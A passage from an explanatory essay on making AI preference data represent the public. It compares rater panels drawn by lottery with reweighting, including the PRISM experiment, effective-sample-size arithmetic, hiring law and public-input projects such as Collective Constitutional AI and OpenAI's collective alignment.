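3. The developer either draws one panel and trains only on its members' comparisons, or keeps everyone and weights each rater by their chance of selection.
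4. Each rater's weight is divided equally among that rater's comparisons, so doing more work brings no extra influence.

Suppose a pool has 90 graduates and 10 non-graduates, and a panel of ten must have four graduates and six non-graduates. Each non-graduate has a 60% chance of selection and each graduate about 4.4%, so under reweighting a non-graduate counts 13.5 times as much as a graduate. A non-graduate who made 50 comparisons has the same total weight as one who made five.

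Drawing a panel by lottery and reweighting everyone are two ways to target the same mix of people. Sana and colleagues prove that the reweighted training objective equals the panel objective averaged over every panel the lottery could draw. Reweighting uses all the data and avoids the risk of drawing an unrepresentative panel by chance.

They tested both methods on PRISM, using the 1,394 raters with usable comparisons. They set quotas to match American adults on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. Even with a 10% tolerance on each quota, the largest panel they could form had 145 people. They then used DPO to train copies of Meta's Llama models on different sets of comparisons.

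To judge the results, they needed a record of what Americans want from AI. They used 75 rules from Collective Constitutional AI, the public-input project whose principles Buyl and colleagues applied to rater data. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each rule and ranked the models' answers by how well they followed it. The last column shows how many of the four rival models each one beat on an average question, for models with 8 billion parameters:

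| Training data | Raters | Comparisons | Rivals beaten, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel drawn by lottery | 145 | 5,737 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own representative US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.12 |
| Everyone, reweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.93 |
| None (base model) | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons with the full-pool model, the panel's model won 61.8% of the time and the reweighted model won 52.0% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. Both differences were statistically significant, and the order was the same for two smaller models.

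The large gap between the panel and reweighting is puzzling, because the two methods aim at the same mix of people. The amount of data may explain part of the gap. Every model received the same number of training updates, so training went through the panel's comparisons about 20 times and the full pool's twice. The two smallest datasets produced the two best models, as we would expect if repetition helped.

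Sana and colleagues partly address this by retraining the two small-data models with fewer updates, so that their parameters moved about as far as the others' did. The order stayed the same, but training still went through the panel's comparisons about 12 times. A better check would be to train a model on 145 raters picked at random, without quotas, but none of their five models was trained that way. Until someone runs that check, the 61.8% is weak evidence that representativeness made the difference.

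The 52.0% is a fairer measure because the reweighted and full-pool models learned from the same comparisons. The effect is also small, and some of it may come from giving each rater equal volume rather than from matching the population.

The panel roughly matched the US population on seven traits, but most of its members probably couldn't vote in the US. Only 56 of the 145 came from PRISM's US sample, and 27 came from Britain. The quotas applied to one trait at a time, so a panel could have the right number of women and the right number of old people without including any old women. There was no quota for politics. An AI model, GPT-5.2, judged the answers, so the results reflect its interpretation of the 75 rules, which may differ from that of the people who wrote them. The experiment covers only one family of models.

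### The statistical price of reweighting

When a few people stand in for many, their individual quirks have a larger effect on the result. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise answer:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

Suppose 20 of 1,000 raters are over 65 and the target share is 20%. Each older rater needs a weight of 10 (20% ÷ 2%), and each younger rater needs about 0.82 (80% ÷ 98%). The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,653. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000² ÷ 2,653, or about 377, which means the 1,000 paid raters give about the same precision as 377 equally weighted raters.

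| Raters over 65, out of 1,000 | Weight of an older rater, with a younger rater's set at 1 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 116 |
| 20 | 12 | 377 |
| 50 | 4.8 | 679 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 900 |
| 200 | 1 | 1,000 |

Most of the loss in effective size disappears well before the pool is fully balanced. Replacing 80 younger raters with older ones raises the effective size from 377 to 900, which is a strong argument for recruiting a more balanced pool before reweighting. Drawing a panel from the original pool reduces the effective size even more than reweighting does, because with only 20 older raters, the largest panel that is one-fifth older has 100 members.

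Whether reweighting is worth the added random error depends on how much the groups differ. Suppose the developer wants to know what share of the public prefers a gentle answer to a blunt one. In the unweighted pool, older people count for 2% when they should count for 20%, so the result is off by 18% of the gap between the age groups. If 70% of older people and 50% of younger people prefer the gentle answer, the error is 3.6 points. Reweighting removes this error but raises the typical random error from about 1.6 points to 2.6, so it is worthwhile here.

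If the age groups differ by only five points, the error from ignoring age is 0.9 points, and reweighting makes the estimate less accurate on average. The two approaches are equally accurate at a gap of about 11 points. Taubenfeld and colleagues found no age gap above five points on everyday dilemmas, so a developer with this pool would do better to leave such judgments unweighted.

Reweighting also assumes that the 20 older raters resemble other older people. Older people who sign up for online rating work are probably more comfortable with computers than most people their age, and a weight of 10 magnifies the effect of that difference on the results.

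### The law on hiring by group

Recruiting a balanced pool is better than correcting an unbalanced one, but the law can restrict how a company recruits. Ouyang and colleagues didn't say which law stopped OpenAI from hiring InstructGPT's contractors by demographic group. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from choosing staff by race, religion, sex or national origin. An 1866 statute bans racial discrimination in making contracts and protects freelancers as well as employees. A company that rejected white applicants because it already had enough white raters would be taking a serious legal risk.

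PRISM's quotas applied to research participants rather than staff. Quotas work for people who give an hour to a study, but they seem harder to apply to contractors who rank outputs full-time for months. A company has safer options, such as advertising in more places, translating its instructions and offering hours that suit parents or retired people.

Reweighting avoids the hiring problem, since the company can hire every qualified applicant and pay them equally. But the company has to know each rater's traits and link them to that rater's comparisons, which an anonymous survey like InstructGPT's doesn't allow. European law gives special protection to data on ethnicity, religion and political opinions, and raters may not want an employer to have it. Sana and colleagues note that few public datasets record such traits and recommend strong governance for anyone who collects them.

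### Asking the public for principles

Developers can also leave the rater pool unchanged and ask the public to help write the principles that guide AI feedback. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project recruited about 1,000 American adults, broadly representative by age, gender, income and region, for a project called Collective Constitutional AI. According to Sana and colleagues, participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The process produced 75 rules, but the average person cast fewer than 40 votes, so most people judged only a small share of the statements.

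Anthropic trained a research model on these rules. The project's 2024 paper reports that the model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles, and did about as well at language and mathematics. The effect on Anthropic's products was smaller. The company added a principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude 3.

In 2025, OpenAI asked roughly 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible answers to prompts on sensitive subjects and explain their choices, instead of asking them for rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compares these rankings with those of an AI model instructed to apply the company's *Model Spec*. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

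The 80% is hard to interpret because the AI model had already learned from data on human preferences. It could have agreed with participants for that reason rather than because the *Model Spec* matched their views. OpenAI also chose the prompts. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, roughly eight times the country's share of the world's population, and all could read English.

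OpenAI's staff and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which then went through internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the work, quotes one change that OpenAI adopted. The *Model Spec* already allowed general persuasive political content, and the new wording makes clear that this includes content about a particular politician, party or campaign, as long as it addresses a broad audience.

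Many participants also wanted the model to write political messages tailored to particular people, and a large share supported erotica for consenting adults. According to OwnYourAI, OpenAI rejected tailored messages because of the danger of large-scale political targeting, and postponed erotica until it had better safeguards.

The decision on political messages seems defensible because participants judged one conversation at a time. A single tailored message looks harmless, but a million could distort an election. The decision also shows how little weight the participants had. In Coyne's terms, they supplied evidence but had no authority. OpenAI acknowledges that it never asked them whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, and that it is less likely to adopt changes to its highest-level rules.

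More recently, researchers have tried to collect better evidence by recording people's reasons. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents an OpenAI dataset that pairs contested prompts with scoring criteria written by the public, and finds that these criteria help predict how other people rank answers. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) proposes generating a whole constitution from the reasons and values of a wide range of people.

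Even with better evidence, participants will have authority only if a company commits to following their answers. The company could start with questions where a bad answer would do little harm to anyone outside the conversation, such as how bluntly a model should criticise a conspiracy theory.
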